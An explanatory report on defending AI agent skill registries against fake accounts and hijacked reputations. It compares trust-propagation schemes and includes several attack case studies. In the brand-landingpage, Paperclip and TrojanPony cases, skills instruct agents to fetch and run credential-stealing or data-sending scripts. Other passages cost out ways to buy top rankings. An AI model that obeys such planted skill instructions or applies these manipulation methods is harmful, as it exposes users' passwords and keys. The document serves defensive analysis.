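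Phone checks work better if the registry refuses virtual numbers, which vendors can buy cheaply by the thousand. According to the University of Cambridge, these numbers often carry data that identifies the company behind them, and many platforms block them. An attacker then has to pay for numbers on physical SIM cards. But vendors use one SIM card for hundreds of platforms, so an attacker pays only a small part of the card's cost.

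A deposit can be much larger than a fee because honest users get it back. If the registry catches half of all fake accounts and keeps their deposits, a $390 deposit costs the attacker an average of $195 per account. But someone has to decide who loses the money, and if a registry used the shared-funder test from the blockchain study, honest customers of the same exchange could lose their deposits. Friedman and Resnick show that an entry fee high enough to deter a rich cheat can keep out honest people with little money, and the same problem applies to large deposits.

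Proof of personhood aims to give each person exactly one identity. Ford and Strauss proposed "pseudonym parties", where people meet in person and each receives one online persona. Friedman and Resnick describe a more private form of identity certification, in which a certifier checks a person's identity and then signs a new pseudonym for them without seeing it. They compare this to signing the outside of a sealed envelope containing carbon paper, which copies the signature onto the letter inside. The registry can verify that the pseudonym belongs to a distinct person without finding out who it is. If someone uses a new pseudonym immediately, the certifier might still guess from the timing whose it is.

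Neither scheme stops people from selling or lending their identity. An attacker would then pay whatever those people charge, which could be very little if they don't otherwise use the registry.

Any of these checks can backfire if too few honest users complete it. Suppose accounts cost $0.10 and each can add one download per skill. Matching the ClawHub average of 579 downloads would cost an attacker about $58. Now suppose the registry counts only verified accounts, which cost $1 each, but only 5% of honest users verify. The average skill would have about 29 counted downloads, and an attacker could match it for $29, half the original cost, even though each account costs ten times as much. A check helps only if it raises the price of an account by a larger factor than it reduces the honest count.

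### People who run many agents

Someone with fifty agents may install the same skill fifty times, and every installation is real. A registry can't easily distinguish this owner from an attacker with fifty fake agents, so counting one vote per owner is safer. Xiong and colleagues similarly recommend limiting influence per principal, meaning the person or organisation behind a group of addresses. Each agent could still have its own login key, which the owner could cancel if someone stole it. The owner would complete a phone or personhood check once, however many agents they ran.

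Companies that host agents for other people are harder to count. If a company sends requests for 5,000 customers through one account, counting that account as one user ignores nearly all of them. Counting every customer the company reports would let the company, or anyone who broke into its systems, invent new ones. The registry could let the company vouch for its customers up to a fixed limit, but it would have to decide how much to trust each company.

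## Can trust be passed through a network so that fake accounts gain nothing?

A registry could trust some accounts more than others instead of making accounts harder to create. In trust propagation, a registry or user starts from parties it already trusts, called seeds, and works out how far to trust a stranger from the chains of trust that lead from the seeds to that stranger. A thousand fake accounts that vouch only for each other then get no trust. Some of these methods are Sybil-proof, meaning that an attacker provably gains nothing from extra fake identities, though the proofs use a narrower definition of "gain" than a registry's operators might want. The methods also need links that an attacker can't easily create, and anyone can download or star a free skill.

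### Why equal treatment fails

Accounts can be represented as points in a network, with an arrow wherever one account trusts another. A reputation function uses this network to give each account a score. It is symmetric if the scores depend only on the pattern of arrows, so that renaming the accounts doesn't change their scores. Download totals are symmetric, and so is PageRank, Google's original method, in which a web page ranks high if high-ranking pages link to it. Cheng and Friedman proved in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* (2005) that no symmetric function is Sybil-proof unless it gives every account the same score.

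In the proof, an attacker starts out ranked below an honest publisher, Hana. The attacker makes a fake copy of every other account, with the same arrows between the copies, and attaches the copies to its own account just as the originals are attached. The network now has two identical halves that meet at the attacker's account. Swapping the halves leaves the pattern unchanged, so any symmetric function must give Hana and her copy the same score. The attacker now owns an account that ties with Hana's.

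Few attackers would copy a whole registry, but *Network Economics* (Loiseau, 2016) gives a stronger version of the theorem that holds even if the attacker can add only one account.

The argument fails if trust starts from chosen seed accounts. The attacker can copy a seed's arrows, but the copy isn't a seed, so swapping the two halves changes the network. The same is true if each user measures trust from their own position.

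Measuring trust from a particular user's viewpoint makes Sybil-proofness possible but doesn't guarantee it. One simple Sybil-proof rule scores each account by the length of the shortest chain of trust from the user. The user can reach fake accounts only through links the attacker already has, so none of them can be closer to the user than the attacker was before. However, this rule ignores how many people endorse an account, so an endorsement from one careless friend counts as much as endorsements from fifty careful ones.

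Some systems for agents still have no seeds. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) describes Cairn, a service where agents look up a tool's ratings before using it and add their own afterwards. In simulations, dishonest raters did little harm while they were a minority, but the scores failed suddenly as their share approached half. Cairn's live collection held 933 ratings of 218 tools and data sources, or about four each, so five fake raters could outnumber everyone else who had rated a typical tool.

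### EigenTrust and the importance of seeds

Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina (2003), in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, designed a seeded method for file-sharing networks, where malicious users were handing out corrupted files. It finds the scores that satisfy

t = (1 − a)Cᵀt + ap

- t is the list of trust scores, one per account, which add up to 1.
- C is a table in which the entry c_ij is the share of account i's trust that goes to account j. Each account's shares add up to 1, so nobody can create extra trust by praising more people.
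- Cᵀ is the same table with rows and columns exchanged. Multiplying it by t adds up the trust each account receives, weighted by the scores of the accounts that give it.
- p says where trust starts. Each seed has an equal share and every other account has zero.
- a is the fraction of trust that returns to the starting accounts at each step.

In the original design, account i's trust in account j is the number of good downloads i has had from j minus the number of bad ones, or zero if the difference is negative. An account that trusts nobody passes its share to the seeds.

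The scores also describe a random walk. A walker starts at a seed. At each step, it jumps back to a seed with probability a and otherwise follows an arrow, choosing each with probability c_ij. An account's score is the share of time the walker spends there.

Suppose a is 0.15 and, at each step, 1% of the trust held by honest accounts leaks to the attacker over attack edges, which are links of trust from an honest party to one the attacker controls. Suppose also that the attacker's accounts pass nothing back. If x is their total share of trust and u is the share of restarts that land on them, then

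x = 0.85 × [x + 0.01 × (1 − x)] + 0.15u

which gives x = (0.0085 + 0.15u) / 0.1585. If the walk restarts only at honest seeds, u is zero. If it restarts at a random account, as in ordinary PageRank, u is the fraction of accounts that are fake.

| Fake accounts as a share of all accounts | Attacker's trust, restarts at honest seeds | Attacker's trust, restarts anywhere |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.4% | 53% |
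| 90% | 5.4% | 91% |
| 99% | 5.4% | 99% |

If the seeds are honest, the number of fake accounts doesn't affect how much trust the attacker gets in total. The attacker still gets more than 1%, because leaked trust stays in the attacker's region until the walker next jumps back to a seed.

Limiting the attacker's total trust doesn't limit the rank of a single account, though. Suppose all the leaked trust goes to one account. If that account trusts nobody, its share returns to the seeds at the next step, and it scores about 0.84%. If the attacker adds a fake account and has the two trust each other, the walker moves back and forth between them, and the main account's score more than triples to 2.9%. Another ten thousand fake accounts would add nothing to that score. On a registry with 1,000 honest accounts, 2.9% is about thirty times the honest average.

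EigenTrust is therefore Sybil-resistant but not Sybil-proof. A registry can prevent this particular trick by scoring each account on how likely the walker is to reach it at least once before jumping back, so that repeat visits don't raise the score.

Kamvar and colleagues call the seeds essential and warn that none must belong to the attacker. In their simulations, EigenTrust still reduced bad downloads when up to 70% of users colluded against it. *Sybil-Resistant Service Discovery for Agent Economies* (2025) applies a similar idea to AI agents that pay for services, treating each payment as an endorsement weighted by the payer's reputation. A service therefore gains no reputation from customers who have none, however many there are.

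### Maximum flow

Another method treats trust like water flowing through pipes. Each link has a capacity, and a stranger's score is the most trust that can flow to them from the user without exceeding any link's capacity. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to AI agents that buy online services. Trust flows from a buyer to the providers it has paid, then to other buyers who paid those providers, and from them to providers the first buyer hasn't tried. Each link's capacity is the amount paid.

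Suppose a buyer has paid two honest providers $5 and $3. An attacker creates a hundred fake buyers, and each pays the first honest provider $0.01 and the attacker's own provider $100. The attacker's provider appears to have earned $10,000, but this cost only transaction fees because the attacker was paying itself. A ranking by revenue would put it far ahead. But any trust that reaches the attacker must pass through the hundred one-cent payments, which together can carry only $1, so the attacker's score is $1.

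A cut is a set of links that separates the user from the attacker, and no flow can exceed the capacity of any cut. The buyer's own payments form another cut, so no provider can score more than $8 with this buyer, however much an attacker spends. A single fake buyer who paid the honest provider $1 would have produced the same score as a hundred did, with lower fees.

This protects each score, but an attacker can collect many scores. If the attacker lists fifty providers and the fake buyers pay all of them, each one scores $1, although only $1 reached an honest provider. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) therefore compares the combined score of all an attacker's accounts with what the attacker earned honestly. Maximum flow fails this stricter test. That matters on a skill registry, where the ClawHavoc attackers published dozens of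 copies of the same skill. A registry that used maximum flow would also have to make an attacker's listings share one score, which is hard if they come from different accounts.

Stannat and colleagues say fake accounts can't improve an attacker's rank under maximum flow, while Loiseau says they can. A small example supports Loiseau. Suppose a user's trust can carry 5 units to the attacker and 4 to a rival, and the attacker passes another 3 to the rival. The rival scores 7 and the attacker 5. If the attacker withdraws its endorsement of the rival and makes it from a fake account that nobody trusts, the rival drops to 4 and falls behind. This works only against rivals who depend on the attacker's endorsement, so it is probably a minor problem for a registry.

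### SybilLimit and SybilRank

Other defences use friendships on social networks, which both people have to accept. Yu, Gibbons and colleagues (2008) designed SybilLimit for networks with no central operator. To check a stranger, a user sends many random routes of limited length through the friendship network, and the stranger does the same. The user accepts the stranger if one of the user's routes ends on the same link as one of the stranger's.

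Two honest people's routes almost always share an ending, for the same reason that a fairly small crowd usually includes two people with the same birthday. Routes from fake accounts mostly stay among fake accounts, because few links connect them to honest ones. SybilLimit also limits how many strangers each ending can admit, so the few routes that reach honest accounts can't let in an unlimited number of fakes.

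For each link between an attacker and an honest user (an "attack edge"), the number of fake accounts SybilLimit accepts grows only with the logarithm of the number of honest users. Its predecessor, SybilGuard, accepted about 200 times as many in tests on a million-account network. SybilLimit isn't Sybil-proof, since an attacker with one such link can still get several fake accounts accepted.

In *Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services* (2012), Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues present SybilRank, a method for an operator who can see the whole network. It starts with trust at known honest accounts and spreads it for only a few steps, because given enough steps, trust would cross the attack edges and even out everywhere. It then divides each account's trust by its number of friends, and moderators inspect the accounts with the lowest results.

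Tuenti, a Spanish social network, tried SybilRank on its users. Of the 200,000 accounts it ranked as most likely to be fake, about 90% deserved suspension. When moderators followed up users' complaints instead, only about 5% of the accounts they inspected were fake. SybilRank therefore used moderators' time well, but these figures don't measure how many fake accounts it missed.

Both methods assume that there are few attack edges and that the honest part of the network is "fast mixing", meaning that where a short random walk ends depends little on where it started. If honest users form separate groups, trust from the seeds may not reach some groups before the walk stops, which makes their members look fake. On a skill registry, those members could be developers who work in a less common language or a specialised field.

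There is evidence against both assumptions. Yu and colleagues criticised SybilGuard for assuming fast mixing, which nobody had confirmed in real networks. They found some support for it in their own data, but in 2010 Mohaisen, Yun and Kim measured several social networks and found slower mixing than these designs assumed. Separate communities also help attackers, who can aim their friend requests at the community around a seed.

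The assumption that attack edges (links between fake and real accounts) are few has held up worse. *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild* (Yang, Wilson and colleagues, 2014) studied 650,000 fake accounts on Renren, a Chinese social network, and found that they didn't form the tight clusters these methods are designed to detect. *Íntegro* (2017) notes that simple social engineering lets attackers befriend many real users. According to *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026), Schoenebeck, Snook and Yu showed that attacks from the thinly connected periphery of a network also defeat methods of this kind.

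Íntegro tries to predict which real users will accept requests from strangers, and gives their links less weight. Boshmaf (2016) reports that it reached up to ten times SybilRank's precision when Tuenti tried it. Precision can't exceed 100%, so wherever that tenfold gap held, at most 10% of the accounts SybilRank flagged were fake. SybilRank's 90% precision in the earlier trial evidently depended on the network at the time, or on how far down the list the moderators looked.

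More attack edges also weaken EigenTrust. If honest accounts in the earlier example passed 10% of their trust to the attacker's region at each step instead of 1%, that region would hold 36% of all trust instead of 5.4%, even if every seed were honest.

### Judging raters by their record

A registry could also ignore who trusts whom and give each rater as much influence as their past ratings deserve. Resnick and Sami did this in 2007 with the influence limiter. For each user, the system keeps a small reputation R for every rater. When a rater gives an opinion on an item, the system moves its prediction of whether the user will like the item only a fraction R of the way towards that opinion. Once the user has tried the item, the rater's reputation changes by

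R × (squared error of the old prediction − squared error of the rating)

Suppose a new rater starts with reputation R = 0.001, the current prediction is 0.5, and the rater predicts 1, meaning the user is certain to like the item. The prediction moves to 0.5005. If the user likes the item, the rater's reputation grows by a quarter. If not, it falls by three-quarters. A rater who repeats the current prediction gains no reputation.

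Raters can therefore do harm only by giving up reputation, and they gain more only by improving predictions. A thousand fake raters who each start at 0.001 can together do at most 1 unit of net damage, equivalent to one completely wrong prediction. The drawback is that honest raters' early opinions hardly count. If each correct rating raises a rater's reputation by a quarter, the rater needs 31 of them to reach full influence. The system would have to start everyone at a millionth to get the same protection from a million fake raters, and an honest rater would then need 62 correct ratings, only twice as many.

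DSybil (Yu, Shi and colleagues, 2009) applies a similar idea to sites where people vote on items. A user's trust in a voter grows when the user likes something the voter recommended and shrinks after a bad recommendation. The system stops adding trust when an item already has enough trusted votes, so fake accounts can't build a record by voting for obvious favourites. The number of bad recommendations a user receives grows only with the logarithm of the number of fake voters. In the evaluation, recommendations stayed good even when an attacker controlled a million machines and used the best possible strategy.

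These guarantees depend on voters who rate many items and share the user's judgement, but few people rate skills at all. Limiting the damage each account can do also isn't enough if accounts are free. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (2014) bounds the harm each dishonest user can do, but acknowledges that the bound isn't tight enough to discourage an attacker from creating many fake accounts.

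Malicious skills pose a worse problem because both systems learn from what the user thinks afterwards. A skill that manages email well while copying passwords gets a good review from its victim, and the fake accounts that recommended it gain influence. The influence limiter would be much better at detecting useless skills than at detecting theft. Using later malware findings as the feedback might help, though these could arrive months after the damage.

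### A test on 66 million payments

Ramji and colleagues provide the best evidence on how flow-based trust works with real agents. They collected records of 66 million payments, worth $6.1 million in total, made over 157 days in 2026 through x402, a payment system that agents use to buy online services. The median payment was one cent. The researchers work for Circle, which issues the digital dollars that most of these buyers paid with, so the company has an interest in showing that payment records are useful.

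They tested whether each ranking method could predict which new provider a buyer would pay next, and how much an attacker would have to spend to rank high. For the predictions, they used 90 days of payments up to 21 June and 813 buyers who then paid an established provider for the first time. For the attacks, they added a malicious provider and any number of fake buyers to the same data and calculated the cheapest way to reach a given rank with all 813 buyers.

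In the table, "similar buyers" are those who have paid at least one of the same providers.

| Ranking method | Buyers whose next provider came first | Cost of first place | Cost of a top-ten place |
|---|---|---|---|
| All payments received | 3.7% | $217,539 | $848 |
| Amount similar buyers spent | 12.1% | $0.02 | $0.02 |
| Number of similar buyers | 23.2% | $358 | $100 |
| Strict maximum flow | 4.8% | $4,673 | $1,701 |
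| Flow with separate copies | 20.0% | $4,330 | $961 |
| Flow with pooled copies | 22.8% | $8,259 | $1,145 |

Strict maximum flow resists attacks but predicts badly. No provider can score more than the buyer has spent in total, and for 78% of buyers, several providers reached that ceiling together. The method then has to break ties at random.

The two looser versions can give a new provider a higher score. Suppose a buyer has paid a provider $4. One similar buyer paid $8 to that provider and $8 to a new one, and another paid $1 to each. Under strict maximum flow, the two similar buyers share the $4, so the new provider scores 4. With separate copies, each has its own $4, so the new provider scores 4 + 1 = 5. With pooled copies, they share $8 and the larger spender can use most of it, so the new provider scores 8. Ramji and colleagues proved that under all three versions an attacker's score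 can't exceed what its fake buyers have paid to honest providers.

The pooled version predicts almost as well as counting similar buyers, and reaching first place costs 23 times as much. The table gives its accuracy as 22.8% because that figure uses the same payment weighting as the $8,259 cost. The 23.6% in the paper's introduction uses a different weighting.

The absolute costs are less reassuring. Ranking first for all 813 buyers costs about $10 per buyer, and ranking in the top ten costs about $1.41. An agent that asks for ten results and reads their descriptions might choose the attacker's listing from any position. Targeting fewer buyers also lowers the total cost. Ranking first for just the largest buyer, who had spent $12,612, costs $291. An attacker who only wants to sell bad services may not recover that, but one who can steal a wallet probably would.

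The proof holds only if the attacker controls none of the providers the buyer has already paid. An attacker could break this condition by first making an honest sale to the buyer, or by taking over a provider the buyer uses. Suppose the buyer has paid $5 to a provider the attacker runs. A hundred fake buyers each pay that provider $5 and the attacker's new provider another $5, and all the money returns to the attacker. Strict maximum flow still caps the new provider's score at $5. The versions with separate or pooled copies rank more accurately but lack this cap, so the score is $500. The attack costs only $3.40 in fees, at the study's average of $0.017 per payment.

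The accuracy figures have limits too. Ramji and colleagues started with 136,646 buyers, but only 3,656 bought anything in the following 30 days, so the 813 are an unusually active group. A correct prediction of the next purchase may also point to a bad provider, since buyers can all make the same mistake. A new buyer has no payment history for trust to flow through, so it needs another guide, such as a curated list.

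### Limiting the loss instead of the rank

*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) limits payments and leaves the ranking unchanged. It gives every link of trust a capacity in money, and a payment goes through only if links with enough free capacity connect the sender to the receiver. The payment reserves that capacity, which becomes free again if the sender is satisfied and is permanently lost otherwise.

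Suppose only two links lead from honest agents to an attacker's accounts, and each has a capacity of $10. The honest agents together can have at most $20 at risk, even if the attacker creates thousands of accounts and links them to each other with capacities of $1,000. In tests with up to 10,000 fake identities, losses stayed within the limit.

An attacker can also pose as a buyer and leave false complaints to use up the capacity between honest agents. AgentValve makes this expensive because the attacker must first pay honest providers to get any capacity into their part of the network, and each complaint uses up some of it. Capping the length of the chains limits how much honest capacity the attacker can destroy per dollar.

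Approving a payment costs about $0.04 to $0.21 on Ethereum. That is reasonable for a $50 purchase but about 4 to 21 times the median x402 payment of one cent. For skills, the bigger obstacle is that the limit covers only money that passes through the system. A free skill involves no payment, and the harm from a stolen password has no fixed maximum. If the victim doesn't notice the theft and reports satisfaction, the attacker's capacity is restored.

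### What happens when links are free

The tea project attached money to links that anyone can create. It promised cryptocurrency tokens to maintainers of open-source software and scored packages with a method modelled on PageRank, so a package's score rose when other packages depended on it. Developers declare dependencies in a text file, without paying or needing permission from the other package's maintainers.

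After tea launched a test version with rewards in early 2024, people flooded npm with junk packages to collect tokens. In November 2025, Amazon's security researchers reported more than 150,000 npm packages linked to this token farming. Many had no useful function and listed one another as dependencies. Most didn't contain malware, but npm had to store and remove them, and users had to sift through them when searching.

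In a PageRank without seeds, each new package starts with a small share of trust, which it can pass to the package its owner wants to promote. The third column of the EigenTrust table shows this case, in which the attacker's trust rises with the number of fake accounts. Seeds would have made the junk packages nearly worthless, as long as established packages didn't depend on them. But the reward also gives established maintainers a reason to sell such a link, which is easy to do because adding it takes only one line in a text file.

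### Trusting people who read the code

Two tools for the Rust programming language pass trust through people who review code. One of them, cargo-crev, lets developers publish signed reviews of packages and state which other reviewers they trust and how much. The tool starts from the user's identity and follows these statements to find reviews the user can rely on. A thousand fake reviewers who trust each other have no effect until someone in the user's network trusts one of them.

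Mozilla's cargo-vet, released in 2022, is stricter. A project keeps a list of the package versions its own people have checked, and can import the lists of organisations it chooses. It can't automatically import the lists of organisations that those organisations trust. The developers set this limit to keep trust direct and easy to understand. An attacker therefore has to deceive the project itself or an organisation whose list it imports.

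This safety limits coverage, because someone has to read each version, or at least the changes since the last version checked. A project that adopts cargo-vet usually begins by exempting the packages it already uses, because it can't review them all at once. Both tools show whether someone the user trusts has checked a particular package, but neither ranks the whole registry. For most packages on a large registry, probably no one the user trusts has done a check.

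An agent could apply the same rule to skills and install only versions that at least one of its owner's chosen reviewers has approved. Fake downloads would then not directly affect what it installs, though they could still affect which skills reviewers decide to read.

### A costly link for free skills

Maximum flow works on payments because a fake buyer has to give real money to an honest provider before it can pass on any trust. Downloads don't require such a payment. Suppose a registry used maximum flow with downloads as links, and a user had downloaded eight skills. If eight fake accounts downloaded those skills and the attacker's skill, the attacker would get the highest possible score for that user. If the fake accounts downloaded every skill on the registry, the attacker would get the highest possible score for every user with eight skills or fewer. At $0.50 per account, the eight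 accounts would cost $4.

A registry therefore needs links that an honest party has to grant, or that an attacker can get only by giving an honest party something valuable. Payment meets this requirement where publishers charge for their skills, but most don't. A registry could use payment histories from other services, though many users have none. Ratings tied to a proven purchase would also be stronger than those on ERC-8004, over 98% of which include no proof of payment or of a task, according to Zhang and colleagues.

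A registry could also weight links by continued use. When Ramji and colleagues weighted links by the number of different days on which a buyer had paid a provider, the pooled method's accuracy rose to 25.5%, the highest they report for that method. An attacker then has to wait as well as pay. With free skills, the attacker would only have to wait, and could do so with a thousand fake accounts at once. The registry would also need reliable reports of execution, which ClawHub doesn't collect.

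Accepted work is harder to fake. If the maintainers of an established project have merged someone's code many times, honest people have spent time checking that work and found it useful. Registries could treat these merges as a link from the project to the contributor, and most of the data is already public on GitHub. They would have to give little weight to trivial changes, since an attacker can correct spelling mistakes in a hundred projects in an afternoon. This method would also favour programmers over people who write good skills but don't contribute code elsewhere.

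A reviewer's approval is probably the best link for skills, because it concerns the skill itself and the reviewer has a reputation to lose. Reviewing skills also seems more practical than reviewing ordinary software, since many skills are a few pages of instructions and a short script. If one review took ten minutes, reading each of the 64,000 skills that Saha and colleagues counted on ClawHub would take about 10,700 hours, or a little over five years of full-time work for one person. Updates would add to that, and checking a long script carefully would take far longer. But reviewers could start with the few thousand skills that people use, and agents could do some of the reading.

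## What happens when an attacker takes over a reputation that was earned?

A registry that ignored every fake account could still rank malicious skills near the top. Downloads, stars and trust scores are attached to a name, but any harm comes from the files currently delivered under that name. An attacker who gets malicious files into a trusted place, or changes the files behind a trusted name, doesn't need fake users.

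### Borrowing the stars of a popular collection

In June 2026 the security firm AIR tested how easily a stranger's skill could pick up someone else's popularity. According to The Hacker News, a security news site, the skill, `brand-landingpage`, offered to build web pages with Google's design tool Stitch. AIR proposed adding it to a GitHub collection of 156 skills with about 36,000 stars, and the maintainers merged it after a few days. The skill, which nobody had used, then appeared with the collection's stars. AIR then ran an Instagram advertisement aimed at marketers, salespeople and designers.

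The skill directed the agent to set up Stitch using documentation at a web address that looked like Google's but belonged to AIR. At first the address led to the real documentation. Once many people had installed the skill, AIR replaced the page with instructions for agents to download and run a script. The script sent AIR the user's email address and did nothing else.

In *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, Hoppe (2026) checked the traces on GitHub and found the file still publicly available in September. The file contains instructions for the agent to treat the linked documentation as the "ground truth", install whatever is missing and avoid troubling the user with technicalities. Hoppe notes that an honest author would write much the same for a new tool. Only the address was wrong, and a reviewer would have needed to know Stitch's real address to notice.

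Anyone can therefore confirm what the skill said and how it entered the collection. But the claim that it reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts, rests on AIR's own count, and The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* notes that nobody has independently confirmed it. AIR also didn't run the advertisement for a skill without borrowed stars, so even if the count is right, most of those agents may have come from the advertisement rather than the stars.

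The merge, which was an attack edge, matters more than the 26,000. AIR says the whole experiment took less than an hour to prepare, so a single merge is weak evidence of trust. A registry could give each skill its own star count, which would have left `brand-landingpage` with almost no stars.

### Copying a skill and changing it later

In August 2026 Zenity Labs reported a campaign that began on 2 July, when an attacker copied the public code of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, into a GitHub organisation with nearly the same name. Three days later the copy's skills appeared on skills.sh, still identical to the harmless originals, and one already showed 2,264 installs. Zenity Labs doesn't explain where those installs came from.

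On 11 July the attacker added a setup guide with instructions for agents to download and run a program that stole passwords and keys. Each skill's main file still described ordinary work and directed agents to the guide only if Paperclip needed installing. The leading skill was eighth on the site's trending list that day. The family of skills stayed up until 2 August, when GitHub and Vercel, the company behind skills.sh, removed it within 12 hours of hearing from Zenity Labs.

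By then the family's counters added up to more than 1.7 million installs. Several skills showed nearly 300,000 each, and six counters of that size would make up the whole total. If people usually installed the skills together, which would explain the similar counts, there were closer to 300,000 installations, and one user may have made many of them.

The same attacker also published two malicious packages on PyPI. Outside researchers spotted one in under two hours and the other within an hour, while the skills kept gaining installs for three weeks. Real attacks rarely allow such a close comparison, and this one suggests that far fewer people were checking new skills than new Python packages.

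TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that Zenity Labs found hundreds of empty package names that someone had reserved, apparently for later attacks. If registries start to favour older names, attackers may already have a stock of them.

AIR reported a similar campaign in November 2026, which it named TrojanPony. Since July, an attacker had been publishing "improved" copies of popular skills, including ponytail and andrej-karpathy-skills, according to ThreatRoundup's *Fake 'Improved' Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026). The copies worked like the originals but also installed a trojan on Windows computers. By 26 November the attacker's first account was gone, but AIR still counted 487 affected repositories. Of these, 413 were forks, which are copies made by other GitHub accounts, and another 20 belonged to a real developer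 whose access token the attacker had stolen. Zahn found in *Fake Claude Code skills install a Windows password stealer* that one fake was still on skills.sh on 29 November, with clean results from three scanners.

TrojanPony probably used fake popularity as well. Five of its repositories had a combined 2,482 stars, and AIR's researchers suspect someone inflated the number, according to 凤凰网's *速查：专盯AI Skills的新型攻击肆虐网络，超480个开源仓库沦陷* (2026). ThreatRoundup also reports that 50 bots forked a fake computer game carrying the same malware. Removing those stars and forks would have left the familiar skill names and working features in place.

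### A harmless tool that changed

Postmark is an email delivery service. In September 2025 a developer published an MCP server for it on npm as `postmark-mcp`, reusing code from Postmark's official project. Koi found that the first 15 versions worked as promised. Version 1.0.16 added one line, which sent a hidden copy of every email to the developer's server.

Checking that each account belongs to a different person would probably not have stopped this. According to Koi, the developer used a real name and had a GitHub profile full of legitimate projects.

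Koi presents the case as trust that built up until developers relied on the tool every day, but the reported dates leave only two days between the package's upload and its malicious version, which is hardly long enough to earn a reputation. *First Malicious MCP Server Found* (The Hacker News, 2025) reports that the developer uploaded the package on 15 September, and *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (ThaiCERT) dates the malicious version to 17 September.

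The number of victims is also doubtful. Koi assumed that a fifth of 1,500 weekly downloads came from active users, and so guessed that 300 organisations were affected. `postmark-mcp` had 1,643 downloads in all, or about 100 for each version up to the malicious one. Tenable's test packages got more downloads than that from mirrors and scanners alone, so automated systems could account for nearly every download of `postmark-mcp`.

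### Stolen accounts and self-spreading packages

An attacker who steals a publisher's account gets the publisher's reputation and existing users. Many of those users' systems fetch new versions automatically, so the attacker can reach them without appearing in search results.

Shai-Hulud, a family of worms (programs that spread by themselves), appeared on npm in September 2025. Trent (2026), in *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine*, explains how they spread. When a developer installs an infected package, the worm searches the machine for publishing credentials. It then releases infected versions of every package those credentials give access to, and each release infects more developers.

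The table lists important package compromises of 2026, not all of which were caused by this worm. The timeline for Trivy, a program that checks software for known flaws, comes from AgentScout's *Supply Chain Security Crisis* (2026). Schneider's *Dependency cooldowns* describes the attacks on LiteLLM, a library for calling language models, and axios, which handles web requests in JavaScript.

| Target | Start of attack | Route | Time until someone spotted or removed it |
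|---|---|---|---|
| Trivy | 19 March | Stolen maintainer credentials | About 3 hours for the main program, 12 for an add-on |
| LiteLLM | 24 March | Probably the Trivy attack | Hours |
| axios | March | Hijacked maintainer account | Hours |
| TanStack | 11 May | Weaknesses in the automated build system | About 20 minutes |
| keyv and hundreds of others (ChainDrop) | 4 August | Stolen GitHub account | Under two hours |
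| Tensorlake | 8 October | Unclear | About a day at most |

An attacker published infected versions of TanStack, a group of widely used web development libraries, without stealing a password or publishing key. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) explains that the attacker proposed a harmless-looking change, which the project's automated system processed with too many permissions. This let the attacker leave malicious files in a shared store of temporary files. The next genuine release loaded those files, which published 84 infected versions in six minutes. TanStack's developers later acknowledged that the attack could have gone unnoticed for much longer if the malware hadn't accidentally broken their tests.

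ChainDrop, a Shai-Hulud variant, started from the account of the developer who maintains keyv, a storage library with about 127 million weekly downloads. Integrity360's *ChainDrop* dates the attacker's first changes to 09:00 UTC. Elastic, a software company that monitors npm, received an automatic alert between 40 and 100 minutes later, depending on whether the time Elastic gives accounts for daylight saving.

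*ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the affected packages had about two billion monthly downloads. That figure measures use of the packages before the attack, not installs of infected versions. The number of affected packages is also uncertain, as NopalCyber's *Shai-Hulud Resurgence* cites one count of 444 and another of 868. Unit 42 saw the worm run in 10 separate environments, which is a minimum because the firm sees only some computers.

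The worms may also cause damage after discovery. *Shai-Hulud Worm Steals AI Credentials via Tensorlake npm* (Cross, 2026) reports that the version in the Tensorlake package deletes the user's home directory if someone cancels the stolen GitHub tokens. Cancelling stolen tokens is normally the first thing a victim should do.

Skill registries look exposed to the same kind of worm. Nesbitt, who has reviewed how these registries work, describes a common arrangement in which a publisher's only credential is a token that never expires, covers all their skills and is stored unencrypted on their computer. A worm that copied this token could publish malicious versions of every skill the publisher maintains.

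### Trust built over years

Most Linux systems include XZ Utils, a set of compression tools. From 2021 an account named Jia Tan contributed useful work to the project. In 2022 several accounts with almost no other history complained on its mailing list about slow progress and pressed the maintainer to share control. These were probably fake accounts run by the same attacker, though nobody has proved it. Jia Tan became a maintainer and in February 2024 released a version with a backdoor that could have given the attacker access to many Linux servers.

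About five weeks later, an outside developer noticed that remote logins had become slightly slower and traced the cause. A participant in the forum thread *We should all be using dependency cooldowns* attributes the discovery to luck.

The complaints were a Sybil attack aimed at one volunteer instead of a rating or download count, so a few fake accounts were enough. Trust propagation would not have stopped Jia Tan, whose link to the project was real and rested on years of accepted work. In Friedman and Resnick's terms, the attacker had paid a newcomer's dues in full. Dues deter an attacker only if they outweigh the gain from a single betrayal, and secret access to a large share of the world's servers could be very valuable.

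### Fixing the exact files

A content hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing even one character of the file changes the code. An agent that records a skill's hash at installation can refuse any file that doesn't match. This check would have protected people who installed the Paperclip copies before 11 July, or an early version of `postmark-mcp`, until they approved an update.

Most skill software doesn't check a skill's files against a known hash. Nesbitt explains that a skill's "version" usually means whatever its GitHub repository contains when the skill is installed. If an agent keeps a lockfile (a list of what it has installed), the file typically records names and version numbers but not hashes. Registries often calculate the hashes but never send them to the user's software. Automatic updates then replace the files without asking the user, even when a new version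 requests access to another password or key.

An attacker can also register a deleted skill's name if the registry releases it after 90 days. An agent whose lockfile holds only the name and version may then install the attacker's files as if they were the original. The operators of npm and similar registries learned this from attacks, and Nesbitt proposes retiring deleted names permanently.

A hash covers only the files in the package. AIR's skill would have passed every hash comparison, because AIR changed a web page, not the skill. Hashes also don't protect someone who first installs a skill after it has become malicious, and a user who rejects all new files also misses fixes.

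### Should a change reset a skill's reputation?

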